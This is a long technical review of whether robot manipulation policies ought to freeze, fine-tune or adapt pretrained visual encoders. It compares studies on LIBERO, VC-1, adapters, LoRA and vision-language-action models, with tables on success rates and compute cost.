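| What both policies get | What stays uncounted | What tends to gain |
|---|---|---|
| The same task data | Gradient steps, computing time, pretraining | Pretrained encoders, because their extra images are free |
| The same gradient steps | The cost of each step, pretraining | Large encoders, and policies that learn in few steps |
| The same training time | Pretraining | Small heads on stored features |
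| The same lifetime compute | The human time spent on demonstrations | From-scratch networks, unless many tasks share one encoder |

Comparing methods on the same amount of task data, with each trained for as long as it needs, is useful when demonstrations are scarce. But the result holds only for the amount of data tested. Liang and colleagues raised the number of demonstrations per kitchen task from 50 to 1,000 without changing the number of gradient steps. Success rose by 24 to 28 percentage points, even though training used each recorded timestep about a twentieth as often. On their other suite, which uses a two-armed robot, SigLIP 2 gained 35 points between 50 and 500 demonstrations and overtook DINOv3.

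Many papers match the number of gradient steps because it is easy to do. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026), for example, uses the same demonstrations and 21,360 updates on batches of 128 for every frozen encoder. But the same number of steps can require very different amounts of computation. The table shows four of the frozen encoders that Liang and colleagues tested, each with 100,000 training steps on four graphics cards.

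| Frozen encoder | Operations per step | Time for the whole run | Success, kitchen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 54.8 trillion | 18 hours | 32.3% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 83.0 trillion | 26 hours | 18.7% |
| VGGT-Ω, built for 3D geometry | 113.3 trillion | 24 hours | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model | 195.3 trillion | 31 hours | 19.6% |

VGGT-Ω beats DINOv2 by 3 points but uses twice as many operations. With the same number of operations, the DINOv2 policy could have trained for about 207,000 steps, and nobody has tested whether that would close the gap. V-JEPA 2.1 needs fewer operations than VGGT-Ω but takes longer to train, so a paper that claims "equal compute" should state whether it measured operations or training time.

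Lifetime compute includes pretraining. Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, a study of models that answer questions about images, define it as the total over every training stage *s* that produces the final model:

**lifetime compute = Σ Cₛ**

For a frozen encoder, the stages are pretraining and then training the head. A from-scratch policy has only one stage.

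### What equal training time buys

At the speeds Hansen and colleagues measured on the Adroit hand, a policy trained on stored features can make about 88 updates in the time a policy trained from scratch makes one. They rounded the times to a thousandth of a second, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 75 to 105.

With 100 demonstrations of the pen task, the from-scratch policy's 3,900 updates take about 1,026 seconds. In the same time, the frozen policy must encode the demonstrations before it can train on them. Hansen and colleagues' fastest frozen policy took 2.66 seconds to run one episode, including the simulator, so encoding 100 demonstrations of similar length should take less than 266 seconds. That leaves at least 760 seconds for training, enough for about 253,000 updates, or about 65 times as many as the from-scratch policy gets.

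A policy may not benefit from so many updates. Nair and colleagues' results suggest that a lack of demonstrations limited their policies, and Gao and colleagues' robot got worse when they trained its policy head for too long. The spare time is probably better used to encode altered copies of the frames, or to train several heads with different settings and keep the best. Encoding three altered copies of every frame would take at most 798 seconds, still leave time for 76,000 updates, and give the head some of the image variation that helped the from-scratch network so much. Hansen and colleagues trained both kinds of policy for the same number of epochs, so their near-tie on Adroit doesn't show what a frozen encoder could do with equal time.

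The speed advantage also depends on having a small head. In Liang and colleagues' set-up, the head has about 140 million parameters and processes each example with eight different draws of noise. At two operations per weight for each patch, an encoder with 86 million parameters needs about 4.3 trillion operations to process a batch of 128 images, out of about 50 trillion for the whole training step. Storing the features would therefore save less than a tenth of the work. Even compared with training the encoder too, the speedup would be about 1.3 times instead of 88.

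### When pretraining pays for itself

Suppose pretraining costs *P*, a from-scratch policy costs *s* per task, and a frozen one costs *f* per task. For *N* tasks, the totals are

**frozen = P + N × f**

**from scratch = N × s**

and the frozen encoder becomes cheaper once *N* exceeds *P* / (*s* − *f*).

At Hansen and colleagues' speeds for the pen task, *s* is about 17 minutes and *f* about 12 seconds, excluding the one-off encoding. PVR, one of their three frozen encoders, took roughly 190 to 580 GPU-hours to pretrain. The table divides those GPU-hours by different numbers of tasks and adds the 12 seconds. It also includes the 10,000 GPU-hours that Majumdar and colleagues spent in total on VC-1 and its related models.

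| Pretraining cost | Per task, 1 task | Per task, 10 tasks | Per task, 1,000 tasks | Tasks needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190 GPU-hours (PVR, low) | 190 hours | 19 hours | 12 minutes | about 675 |
| 580 GPU-hours (PVR, high) | 580 hours | 58 hours | 35 minutes | about 2,060 |
| 10,000 GPU-hours (VC-1 and its relatives) | 10,000 hours | 1,000 hours | 10 hours | about 35,500 |

Training from scratch takes 17 minutes per task, so for one task or ten, pretraining uses far more graphics-card time than it saves. At 1,000 tasks, it saves time overall only with the shortest pretraining in the table. Including up to 266 seconds of encoding per task would raise the lowest break-even point from 675 tasks to about 900. The table treats an hour on any graphics card as equal, which is crude because PVR's cards were already old in 2022 and newer ones would shorten its pretraining.

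Pretraining can break even in compute after fewer policies when the policies are larger. Brown and colleagues used 1.54 × 10²¹ operations to pretrain an encoder with 0.4 billion parameters. Training one policy in Liang and colleagues' set-up takes about 5 to 20 × 10¹⁸ operations, so this pretraining would take as much compute as training 80 to 310 policies. Spread over ten policies, it adds 8 to 31 times the compute needed to train each one, but over 1,000 policies it adds only 8 to 31%. Training the same encoder from scratch inside every policy would take very roughly 8 × 10¹⁸ more operations per policy than using stored features. On that estimate, pretraining breaks even after about 200 policies.

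But few people would train such a large encoder from scratch on a robot task. If the alternative is a small network, pretraining may never save compute overall. With the reinforcement learning algorithm DrQ-v2, even Hansen and colleagues' fastest frozen encoder was slower than the small network trained from scratch. Here *f* is larger than *s*, so the frozen encoder's extra compute grows with every additional task.

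This comparison assumes that the two policies work equally well, and it counts only compute. Someone who downloads an encoder doesn't have to pretrain it, so for them *P* is zero. Demonstrations also take a person's time. If a frozen encoder saved half an hour of recording per task, most labs would value that more than 17 minutes on a graphics card.

### One recipe, five encoders

Chen and colleagues use the same recipe for every encoder, which makes their comparison unusually tidy. Their policy, CoRP (Compressed Representation Policy), has 48.9 million parameters. Its default encoder is the small DINOv2, which turns each camera image into 256 patch features. A trainable module compresses these to 48 vectors per camera, and the written instruction influences what it keeps. The action head predicts the next 12 actions by flow matching.

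Chen and colleagues trained each CoRP policy on all 40 tasks in four LIBERO groups, for 80,000 gradient steps with a batch size of 392. The policies differed only in the encoder's architecture, its starting weights or whether it stayed frozen. They tested each policy 50 times per task, or 2,000 times in all. The figures are success rates in per cent.

| Encoder | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
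|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 transformer, fine-tuned | 98.2 | 99.4 | 95.8 | 94.4 | 97.0 |
| ResNet-34, from scratch | 91.2 | 97.8 | 72.8 | 66.6 | 82.1 |
| The same transformer, from scratch | 84.4 | 95.6 | 86.0 | 46.4 | 78.1 |
| DINOv2 transformer, frozen | not stated | not stated | not stated | not stated | 77.2 |
| ResNet-34 pretrained on ImageNet, fine-tuned | 85.4 | 98.8 | 37.0 | 76.8 | 74.5 |

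The frozen encoder trails the ResNet-34, the better network trained from scratch, by 4.9 points. Chen and colleagues instead compare the frozen encoder with the transformer trained from scratch, and call those two equal.

It is less clear whether the 4.9-point difference is real. Its standard error from chance in the 2,000 test episodes is about 1.3 points, but that excludes variation between training runs. Chen and colleagues trained each version only once, with the same random seed. In *JEPA Dots*, the success rates of three training runs of one policy on the same 40 tasks had a standard deviation of 2.6 points. If CoRP varies as much, single runs of two equally good versions would often differ by 3 or 4 points. The 19.8-point gap between the fine-tuned and frozen encoders is far too large to come from such variation.

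The poor result for ImageNet pretraining comes entirely from the Goal group. On the other three groups, the pretrained ResNet averages 87.0% and the from-scratch one 85.2%. All ten Goal tasks share a scene, so the policy must use the instruction to select the task. A small classifier could still identify the task from the policy's internal features, so Chen and colleagues conclude that the pretrained ResNet lacks fine visual detail. But Goal success also fell from 95.8% to 55.8% when they kept the fine-tuned DINOv2 and passed on all 256 patches instead of 48 vectors. Goal scores evidently depend a lot on how the policy combines the instruction with the image, and the pretrained ResNet's 37.0% may be due more to a poor fit with that method than to a flaw in ImageNet features.

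The 77.2% is also not an upper limit for frozen features. Among the four fine-tuned and from-scratch encoders, the best policy had the highest training loss, which suggests that the others had memorised more. The frozen policy had a higher loss than the fine-tuned one and did worse, so it probably had trouble fitting the demonstrations. A larger head or longer training might have helped. By a rough count of operations, using stored features would have let the frozen policy train for about five times as many steps with the same compute. *Patch Policy* reached 98% on the Goal group with frozen patch features, though it used a different encoder, head and way of stating the goal.

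The two DINOv2 policies may also differ in whether the small language network that processes the instruction was trained. In the default version, it trains along with everything else, but Chen and colleagues don't list it among the parts they trained in the frozen version. If they froze it too, some of the 19.8-point difference comes from freezing the language network rather than the visual encoder.

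LIBERO tests a policy on the same 40 tasks it was trained on, with starting positions like those in the demonstrations. Sawada and Kasahara's policy succeeded 77% of the time on three of LIBERO's task groups without using its cameras or joint sensors while it moved. Two encoders that both score about 78% on LIBERO could therefore differ a good deal in how well they represent a scene.

### What the action probe measures

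To explain the gap between the frozen and fine-tuned encoders, Chen and colleagues measured how much the visual features reveal about the right action. They froze each trained policy's visual part and trained a small network, called a probe, to predict the next 12 actions from its output. The probe learned from 80% of the demonstrations of each task and was scored on the other 20%. For predicted actions *â*, demonstrated actions *a* and their average *ā*, the score is

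**R² = 1 − ‖â − a‖² / ‖a − ā‖²**

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average action scores 0.

| Encoder | Probe score (R²) | Success |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 transformer, fine-tuned | 0.81 | 97.0% |
| ResNet-34 pretrained on ImageNet, fine-tuned | 0.73 | 74.5% |
| Transformer, from scratch | 0.59 | 78.1% |
| ResNet-34, from scratch | 0.54 | 82.1% |
| DINOv2 transformer, frozen | 0.24 | 77.2% |

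Chen and colleagues take the frozen encoder's probe score of 0.24 to mean that frozen features keep much less of the detail needed for action. That loss is hard to accept as an explanation of policy success, because the frozen encoder has by far the lowest probe score in the table, yet its policy does about as well as the from-scratch transformer's and better than the pretrained ResNet's. If the fine-tuned DINOv2 is left out, higher probe scores mostly go with lower success. Dong and colleagues likewise found that action error is a poor guide to which encoder gives the best policy.

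The probe also favours encoders that trained on the task. Chen and colleagues trained their policies on every demonstration, including the 20% on which they later scored the probe. An encoder trained on those episodes may have stored something about their actions. The frozen DINOv2 could not have, because only the module that compresses its patches trained on them. A cleaner test would keep those episodes out of the policy's training too.

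### Adding frozen features to a trained encoder

Kim and colleagues matched data and gradient steps more carefully, on two simulated tasks where errors of a few millimetres matter. In one, the robot pushes a square peg into a hole 3 to 15 millimetres wider than the peg. In the other, it pushes a book into a shelf gap 3.5 millimetres too narrow for the book, so the robot first has to pry the neighbouring books apart. Both tasks start with the object already in the gripper.

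Kim and colleagues trained every method for 300,000 iterations with several different numbers of demonstrations, including 30 and 50. For each number, they trained five policies on different random subsets of the demonstrations. Each set of 50 contains the matching set of 30, so an improvement from 30 to 50 comes from adding demonstrations rather than from drawing a luckier set. They saved a checkpoint every 20,000 steps, chose the best on 100 new scenes, and measured the final success rate on 300 others. Choosing among checkpoints lets each method use the length of training that suits it, and measuring success on separate scenes avoids the bias of reporting the best of many checkpoints.

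The from-scratch policy uses a ResNet-18 to process colour and depth images, and also receives a short history of its own actions. The pretrained versions train the same ResNet in the same way, but insert patch features from a frozen DINOv2 or Theia between its third and fourth blocks. Because the frozen features supplement a trained encoder, a tie with the from-scratch policy means that they added nothing useful. If they had replaced the encoder, a tie would mean that they were as good as learned features.

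| Task | DINOv2 features added | Theia features added |
|---|---|---|
| Book, simulated | No better than from scratch | No better than from scratch |
| Peg, simulated, tolerances of 3, 9 and 15 mm | Not tested | About equal to from scratch |
| Book, real robot, 192 or 288 demonstrations | Not tested | Clearly better than from scratch |

Although the simulated results were tied, the from-scratch policy could still improve. It did better on both tasks when Kim and colleagues instead gave it the simulator's exact information about where surfaces touch or nearly touch. An outline of the held object, from a separate segmentation model, helped substantially with the simulated book. The DINOv2 and Theia features therefore either lacked this useful information or held it in a form that the policy couldn't use.

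On the real robot, Theia helped at both budgets. Kim and colleagues trained one policy for each method and budget and ran each policy 30 times, ten times with each of three unseen books. With so few trials, two success rates near 50% have to differ by about 25 points before chance is an unlikely explanation, so the benefit was probably large. But with only one policy per method and budget, a lucky training run could account for some of it. Kim and colleagues suggest that Theia does worse in simulation because it learned from real photographs.

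### Equal updates with unequal policies

*JEPA Dots* reports a much larger advantage for training from scratch, again on the 40 LIBERO tasks. Its policy uses a ResNet-18 trained from random weights to copy the demonstrated actions and to predict its own image features two steps ahead. The paper compares this policy with others that use frozen V-JEPA 2.1 encoders of two sizes. Every policy trained for about 15,000 updates with a batch size of 64.

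| Policy | Trainable parameters | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA Dots, main run | 16.4 million | 90.4 | 95.8 | 88.5 | 64.8 | 84.9 |
| JEPA Dots, mean of three runs | 16.4 million | 88.3 | 94.1 | 86.8 | 58.4 | 81.9 |
| Frozen V-JEPA 2.1, 87 million parameters | 5.6 million | 72.2 | 85.8 | 80.4 | 36.8 | 68.8 |
| Frozen V-JEPA 2.1, 305 million parameters | 5.7 million | 73.0 | 81.9 | 83.3 | 41.4 | 69.9 |

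The main run is the best of the three, so a fairer estimate of the gap is 12 to 13 points rather than 15 to 16. That is still too large for the training seed to explain, but the policies differ in more than freezing. The from-scratch policy has an additional loss and three times as many trainable parameters. The frozen encoders learned from higher-resolution video but receive single frames of 224 by 224 pixels, and one of the two modules that connect them to the head averages all the patches.

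Changes of this kind can matter as much as the encoder. Removing the part of the paper's own policy that uses the instruction to process the image lowered success to 74.2%, from 81.7% for a comparable version, a drop of more than half the gap to the frozen encoders. Freezing the ResNet-18 would not have isolated the effect of pretraining either, because its random weights would have been useless. The missing experiment would train the same policy design with the same losses twice, once on frozen V-JEPA 2.1 and once with that encoder starting from random weights. *JEPA Dots* warns that it compares complete learning set-ups rather than encoders alone.

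Training every policy in a paper for the same number of updates also doesn't make the paper's results comparable with another's. In 15,000 updates, each policy in *JEPA Dots* processed 960,000 examples, or about three for every recorded moment. Chen and colleagues' policies processed 31 million examples from the same benchmark, or about 90 per moment. A frozen encoder scores 69 to 70% with the shorter training and 77% with the longer, but these results can't show how much of the difference is due to the encoder, the head or the thirtyfold difference in training.

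### Studies that count pretraining

None of the robot comparisons discussed so far counts the compute used for pretraining, and there may be no published comparison that does. Hansen and colleagues left it out because an encoder needs pretraining only once and can then serve many tasks. That is reasonable for someone using a pretrained encoder, but it leaves open whether pretraining is an efficient use of compute for robot control.

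Two studies from November 2026 address this question outside robotics, in models that produce text from images. Brown and colleagues trained everything from random weights on common data. With a fixed lifetime budget, a from-scratch encoder did as well as encoders whose pretraining took 7.4 or 15% of the budget, and clearly better than encoders whose pretraining took 60%. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (Ge, Li and Qiu, 2026) matched data and batch size and found a large benefit from a frozen SigLIP 2 encoder, but did not count that encoder's pretraining. When the answer contained digits from a document, providing the image raised accuracy from 62 to 90% with SigLIP 2, but by only 2 to 3 points with raw patches. A copy of SigLIP 2's architecture initialized with random weights did no better than raw patches after 8 billion tokens of training.

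The results are compatible if pretraining mainly provides a head start. Ge and colleagues stopped at 40 billion tokens, while Brown and colleagues' budgets correspond to between 56 billion and 1.1 trillion. An encoder trained from scratch can apparently catch up with enough data. But a robot task has perhaps 10,000 frames, so these studies don't imply that an encoder trained from scratch on robot data would catch up too.

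### Which advantages disappear

In simulation, frozen encoders lose most of their lead in success rate when task data and gradient steps are equal. They tie with or trail from-scratch networks on LIBERO, and adding their features to a trained encoder does not help in simulated insertion. Theia's features still helped on the real robot with data and gradient steps matched, so the simulation results may not extend to real images.

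Comparing policies at equal training time should help frozen encoders with small heads, but none of these studies used the time saved by freezing to train the policy for longer. That experiment would be easy to run. Freezing saves little time with a head of 140 million parameters and none with DrQ-v2.

When pretraining is counted, a frozen encoder saves compute only if it is reused for hundreds or thousands of tasks, not for one or ten. A from-scratch policy wouldn't necessarily do better if it were given the same total compute, including pretraining, because it would soon learn all it could from 50 demonstrations per task.

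The advantage of pretrained weights over random ones is more robust than the advantage of freezing. Chen and colleagues' fine-tuned DINOv2 beat the same transformer trained from scratch by 18.9 points with equal data and equal steps. It would also win at equal training time, because each step takes the same time whatever the starting weights.

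## Deciding whether to freeze, fine-tune or adapt the encoder

Fine-tuning the encoder on the robot task improved Chen and colleagues' policy by 19.8 points, but it cut VC-1's score on MetaWorld from 88.8% to 22.7%. The right choice depends on why the frozen features fall short and how much data is available to correct them.

### Two reasons frozen features fall short

Majumdar and colleagues give two reasons to adapt an encoder. The first is that VC-1 was trained on real video of people, while most of its tests use simulated images of robots. The second is that the features were learned for a different task. Training an encoder to fill in missing patches or match captions doesn't put much weight on the few millimetres between a gripper and a handle.

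Attention maps illustrate the second problem. On their project page, Majumdar and colleagues show that frozen VC-1 attends mostly to edges, boundaries and visually complex areas. After fine-tuning, its attention narrows to the part of the scene that matters for the task, and moves from the area around the object to the object itself and then to the gripper.

The two problems call for different remedies, so it would help to know which matters more. *VLM4VLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate them. The researchers started from Qwen3-VL, a four-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images, and trained it to predict robot actions from BridgeData V2, a collection of real robot recordings. They trained one version with its visual encoder frozen and another with the encoder trainable. They then turned each version into a robot policy, again with the encoder frozen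 or trainable, and tested it on four simulated tasks. The figures are success rates in per cent.

| Visual encoder in the first stage | Frozen while the policy trains | Trainable while the policy trains |
|---|---|---|
| No first stage | 27.6 | 56.3 |
| Frozen | 28.0 | 56.3 |
| Trained on real robot actions | 45.7 | 59.4 |

Freezing the original encoder lowers the success rate by 28.7 points, and training it on robot actions beforehand recovers 18.1 of them. Because that earlier training used only real images, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the main problem is what the features were trained for, rather than the simulator's artificial look. Each rate comes from 96 trials, so the 18-point gain is unlikely to be due to chance, though the 3-point gain in the last column could be.

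However, the experiment rules out only one kind of mismatch. Real pictures of a robot arm at work also look different from most web photographs, and the first stage would have corrected for that too. Training the encoder on the same frames without the actions would have distinguished between the two explanations.

### VC-1 frozen, fine-tuned and adapted

Majumdar and colleagues ran something close to that missing test with VC-1. They compared the frozen encoder with two ways of changing it:

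- **End-to-end fine-tuning** trains the encoder and the control head together on the policy's loss.
- **Continued masked autoencoding** trains VC-1 for another 100 epochs on frames from the task, with the same fill-in-the-patches loss as before. The encoder is then frozen and the head learns as usual.

The last column is for the encoders pretrained only on the task's own frames.

| Test | Frozen | Fine-tuned | Continued autoencoding, then frozen | Task frames only, then frozen |
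|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adroit | 59.3 | 15.9 | 72.0 | 47.3 |
| MetaWorld | 88.8 | 22.7 | 96.0 | 83.4 |
| DeepMind Control | 66.9 | 6.7 | 80.9 | 77.6 |
| Three-fingered robot, simulated | 71.7 | 70.9 | 80.6 | 80.4 |
| Object search | 60.3 | 67.7 | 57.4 | 39.9 |
| Image navigation | 70.3 | 81.6 | 67.0 | 47.6 |
| Mobile picking | 63.2 | 74.0 | 62.4 | 51.6 |
| Three-fingered robot, real | 45.8 | 52.7 | 43.5 | 22.9 |
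| Franka arm, real | 70.0 | 67.5 | 85.0 | 35.0 |

The first four suites have 25 to 100 demonstrations per task. Fine-tuning severely hurts performance on three of them, while continued autoencoding improves it on all four by 7 to 14 points. The next three suites either have 77,000 demonstrations or use reinforcement learning in simulation. On these, fine-tuning improves performance by 7 to 11 points, while continued autoencoding lowers it by 1 to 3.

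Continued autoencoding never uses the demonstrated actions, so it can't teach the encoder which details matter for control. Its success on the first four suites therefore suggests that much of the problem there was a visual mismatch with the pretraining data. Habitat's scenes are scans of real homes, which look more like VC-1's pretraining video, so there was less mismatch to correct. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the two groups also differ in the amount of task data.

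The extra pretraining takes little compute. The suites with few demonstrations have at most 50,000 frames, so 100 epochs come to at most 5 million image presentations, half a per cent of what VC-1 had already received. But on Adroit, MetaWorld and DeepMind Control, frozen R3M scores almost exactly what VC-1 reaches after adaptation, so someone working on those tasks could get most of the gain by using R3M instead, with no extra pretraining.

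Each percentage for the real Franka arm comes from 40 trials. The 15-point gain from continued autoencoding has a standard error of about 9 points, so it is encouraging but not conclusive. The weak result from using only task frames is much clearer. Continued autoencoding didn't help on the real three-fingered robot, which Majumdar and colleagues attribute to having only 300 images for adaptation.

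### Whether overfitting explains the collapse

Majumdar and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning failed because such a large network overfitted to so few frames. Overfitting surely plays some part, since Hansen and colleagues got fine-tuning to work for R3M by randomly shifting the training images. But several results don't fit this explanation well.

The DeepMind Control scores don't fit this explanation well. Fine-tuned VC-1 scored 6.7, below the 9.1 of a frozen transformer of the same size with random weights. A transformer with 86 million parameters, trained from scratch on the same demonstrations, scored 43.5. That network is smaller, but it also has far more weights than the data can determine, and it had no pretraining. The results on the real Franka arm don't fit well either, because fine-tuning on 30 to 250 demonstrations per task did no visible harm there.

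Fine-tuning a large encoder on a small dataset doesn't always end in collapse. The strongest evidence for this comes from *Lossless Adaptation of Pretrained Vision Models For Robotic Manipulation* (Sharma, Fantacci and colleagues, 2023). On Nair and colleagues' MetaWorld tasks, with 25 demonstrations each and no image augmentation, fine-tuning a transformer with 86 million parameters raised success from 19% to 84%.

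The size of the updates is a more likely cause. At the start of training the head has random weights, so the corrections it sends back to the encoder are close to arbitrary, and large steps can destroy good features before the head has learned to use them. Majumdar and colleagues updated the encoder with the same recipe they used to train the head. Dong and colleagues, by contrast, set the encoder's learning rate to one millionth to keep training stable, and found that every encoder they fine-tuned on MetaWorld beat its frozen version. They also trained one policy on 50 tasks with 50 demonstrations each, which is more data in total than VC-1 had.

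When fine-tuning fails, the training loss could help to distinguish overfitting from early destruction of the encoder's pretrained features. An overfitted policy has a very low loss on its own demonstrations, while one whose features were destroyed early may never fit them well. The check takes a minute and indicates whether to add augmentation (for overfitting) or lower the learning rate (for destroyed features).

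Dong and colleagues' results also show that a ranking of frozen encoders is a poor guide to which one to fine-tune:

| Encoder | Frozen | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained to classify ImageNet | 65.0% | 68.3% |
| Masked autoencoder | 62.6% | 64.8% |
| CLIP | 56.2% | 76.5% |

Fine-tuning moves CLIP from last place to first. After five epochs it was at 57.3%, hardly better than when frozen, and most of the gain came over the next fifteen epochs.

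### Adapters

Between freezing an encoder and retraining it lies the option of adding a few new weights inside it. Sharma and colleagues insert small modules called adapters at several depths and train only those and the head. For an input *x* to some layer of the encoder:

**new output = layer(x) + W_up · h(W_down · x)**

*W_down* reduces the features to a much smaller number, *h* is a simple nonlinear function, and *W_up* expands the features again. The adapter's weights start near zero, so at first the encoder behaves as it did before. Removing the adapter restores the original network, which is why the paper calls the method lossless.

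The adapted encoder has one adapter at the first layer and four to six more in later layers. The table gives average success rates in per cent for encoders pretrained to classify ImageNet, in the order frozen / adapters / fine-tuned. The stacking task, in which an arm places one oddly shaped block on another, has 100,000 demonstrations from a trained policy.

| Encoder | Adapter weights | All weights | MetaWorld | Franka Kitchen | Stacking |
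|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet (convolutional) | 0.4 million | 71 million | 44 / 82 / 94 | 12 / 39 / 42 | 14 / 45 / 47 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.4 million | 25 million | 39 / 80 / 88 | 12 / 24 / 25 | 14 / 48 / 49 |
| Transformer | 1.1 million | 86 million | 19 / 78 / 84 | 15 / 26 / 25 | 18 / 49 / 48 |

Adapters train only about 1% as many weights as the encoder contains, yet they match fine-tuning on the kitchen and stacking tasks and come within 6 to 12 points of it on MetaWorld. The gap to the frozen encoders looks larger than it would in most papers, because these encoders were trained only to classify photographs and the kitchen and stacking suites leave out joint readings. When scored by its best checkpoint, as Nair and colleagues did, a fine-tuned ResNet-50 reaches 98% on MetaWorld, compared with 62% for the same network frozen and 78% for frozen R3M. Using R3M as the frozen encoder would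 therefore have closed nearly half of the gap on MetaWorld.

The first-layer adapter alone nearly doubled success on stacking, although it has only 500 to 6,900 weights in the convolutional networks. So few weights at the input can adjust an encoder to unfamiliar colours and textures but can't add much knowledge about stacking blocks, so the result is more evidence that visual mismatch matters in simulation.

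Sharma and colleagues then moved the stacking policies from the simulator to a real robot without any real training data, and ran 100 trials for each of five sets of blocks.

| Encoder and training | Frozen | Adapters | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet, ordinary simulation | 0% | 24% | 35% |
| NFNet, simulation with randomised appearance | 2% | 53% | 52% |
| Transformer, ordinary simulation | not tested | 10% | 0% |

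The fully fine-tuned transformer succeeded 48% of the time in simulation but never on the real robot. It had apparently overfitted to the simulator's appearance, which its simulated score could not reveal. Adapters helped a little, and randomising the simulator's appearance helped the NFNet much more. An NFNet trained from scratch succeeded 5% of the time, so the pretrained weights were still useful.

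Adapters save more storage than training time. A robot with a hundred tasks can store one 86-million-parameter transformer and 1.1 million adapter parameters per task, instead of a hundred copies of the transformer. But an adapter at the first layer changes the output of every later layer, so training can't reuse features stored from the frozen encoder.

### Low-rank updates

A low-rank update, usually called LoRA, makes a similar saving without adding a separate module. It leaves a weight matrix *W* alone and learns a correction made of two thin matrices:

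**W_new = W + B · A**

If *W* has 1,024 rows and columns, it contains about 1.05 million weights. With a rank of 32, *B* is 1,024 by 32 and *A* is 32 by 1,024, so training adjusts 65,536 numbers, or 6% as many. After training, the correction can be added to *W*, so the finished policy runs as fast as the original.

*OpenVLA* (2024) gives the clearest comparison on a real robot. OpenVLA is a vision-language-action model with seven billion parameters, trained on 970,000 robot demonstrations. The experiment adapted a slightly simpler version of the model to two new tasks on a Franka arm, with 50 and 150 demonstrations.

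| What training updates | Weights trained | Memory needed | Success in 33 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 7,188 million | 163 GB | 69.7% |
| Everything except the visual encoder | 6,760 million | 156 GB | 47.0% |
| Visual encoder, word embeddings and last layer | 914 million | 64 GB | 62.1% |
| Word embeddings and last layer | 465 million | 51 GB | 30.3% |
| Low-rank updates throughout, rank 32 | 98 million | 60 GB | 68.2% |

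Freezing the visual encoder lowers performance by 23 points and saves almost nothing, because the encoder contains only 6% of the weights. Low-rank updates perform about as well as full fine-tuning and take 10 to 15 hours on a single A100 processor. The standard errors are around 7 points, so the true difference between the two methods could be 10 points or more in either direction.

Full fine-tuning outscored the frozen encoder only in situations like those in the demonstrations. In the 22 trials with familiar objects, full fine-tuning scored 18.5 and the frozen encoder 10, counting partial successes as half. In the 11 trials with new objects, full fine-tuning scored 4.5 and the frozen encoder 5.5. Eleven trials are far too few to show that freezing helps with new objects, but together with the failed transformer in Sharma and colleagues' transfer test, they are a reason to test fine-tuned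 policies on more than familiar scenes.

### What vision-language-action models do

Most of the large models don't freeze their visual encoders, although earlier work on models that answer questions about images had found that freezing usually gave better results. *OpenVLA* notes that freezing might also preserve what the encoder had learned from the internet, but in its early tests, policies with a trainable encoder succeeded 80.0% of the time and those with a frozen one 46.7%. The paper suggests that the pretrained encoder may miss fine spatial detail.

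That 33-point difference pools results from two quite different models. Fine-tuning raised success from 23 to 30 of 40 trials for the model with a SigLIP encoder, and from 5 to 18 of 20 trials for a reproduction of the LLaVA model. The team stopped testing the frozen version of the LLaVA reproduction on the harder tasks because it performed so badly.

Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in 2026 with newer models. The first pair of columns gives the average number of instructions completed in a row, out of five, on the simulated suite Calvin. The second pair gives success on the four simulated tasks from their earlier experiment.

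| Model | Calvin, trainable | Calvin, frozen | Four tasks, trainable | Four tasks, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion | 3.86 | 2.86 | 48.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 4.06 | 2.82 | 46.8% | 25.5% |
| PaliGemma | 3.51 | 0.50 | 55.3% | 13.3% |

A shortage of trainable weights can't explain the poor results with a frozen encoder. With its encoder frozen, the larger Qwen model still trains 7.6 billion weights, twice as many as the smaller model has in total, yet it performs much worse. Freezing the word embeddings instead of the encoder made little difference.

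Freezing more than the encoder is even worse. In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) froze all the pretrained parts, including the language model, and trained only the new parts that produce the actions, but the policy never succeeded. *VLA-Adapter* (2025) suggests that such failures depend partly on how the new parts connect to the pretrained ones. Its policy works with a frozen backbone because it feeds in trainable query vectors. OpenVLA-OFT, a successor of OpenVLA, fails when frozen, and its corresponding inputs start at zero and stay there.

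Yet unrestricted fine-tuning has a cost too. The part that produces actions, often called the action expert, starts from random weights, and its early corrections can damage the pretrained ones. Driess and colleagues show an older model, π0, picking up a piece of rubbish after an instruction to put away a spoon. Their remedy, knowledge insulation, works like this:

1. The pretrained backbone, visual encoder included, learns to predict robot actions written as tokens, much as it would predict words. It also keeps training on ordinary images and text.
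2. At the same time, the action expert reads the backbone's internal features and learns to produce continuous actions by flow matching.
3. A stop-gradient operation sits between the two. It passes the features on unchanged, but it blocks the expert's corrections from travelling back.

The total loss is

**loss = token loss + α × flow-matching loss**

where α sets the balance, and only the token loss reaches the backbone. *FineART* (2026), which uses the same scheme for a two-armed robot, points out that the operation changes which weights learn and not what the model computes. From the action expert's side the encoder looks frozen at every step, but it keeps improving through the other loss. π0.5 does this in two stages, learning from action tokens first and adding the expert later. A November 2026 survey, *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), lists knowledge insulation among the current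 refinements of such models.

Some models, including SmolVLA, do keep the encoder frozen. *Towards VLA-Dreamer* (2026) argues that this relies on the encoder already capturing the exact position of every object, which training on questions and answers may not ensure. It therefore freezes the encoder from OpenVLA, which has learned from robot data. The argument fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that freezing hurt performance much less when the encoder had been trained on robot actions, but the paper offers it as a hypothesis.

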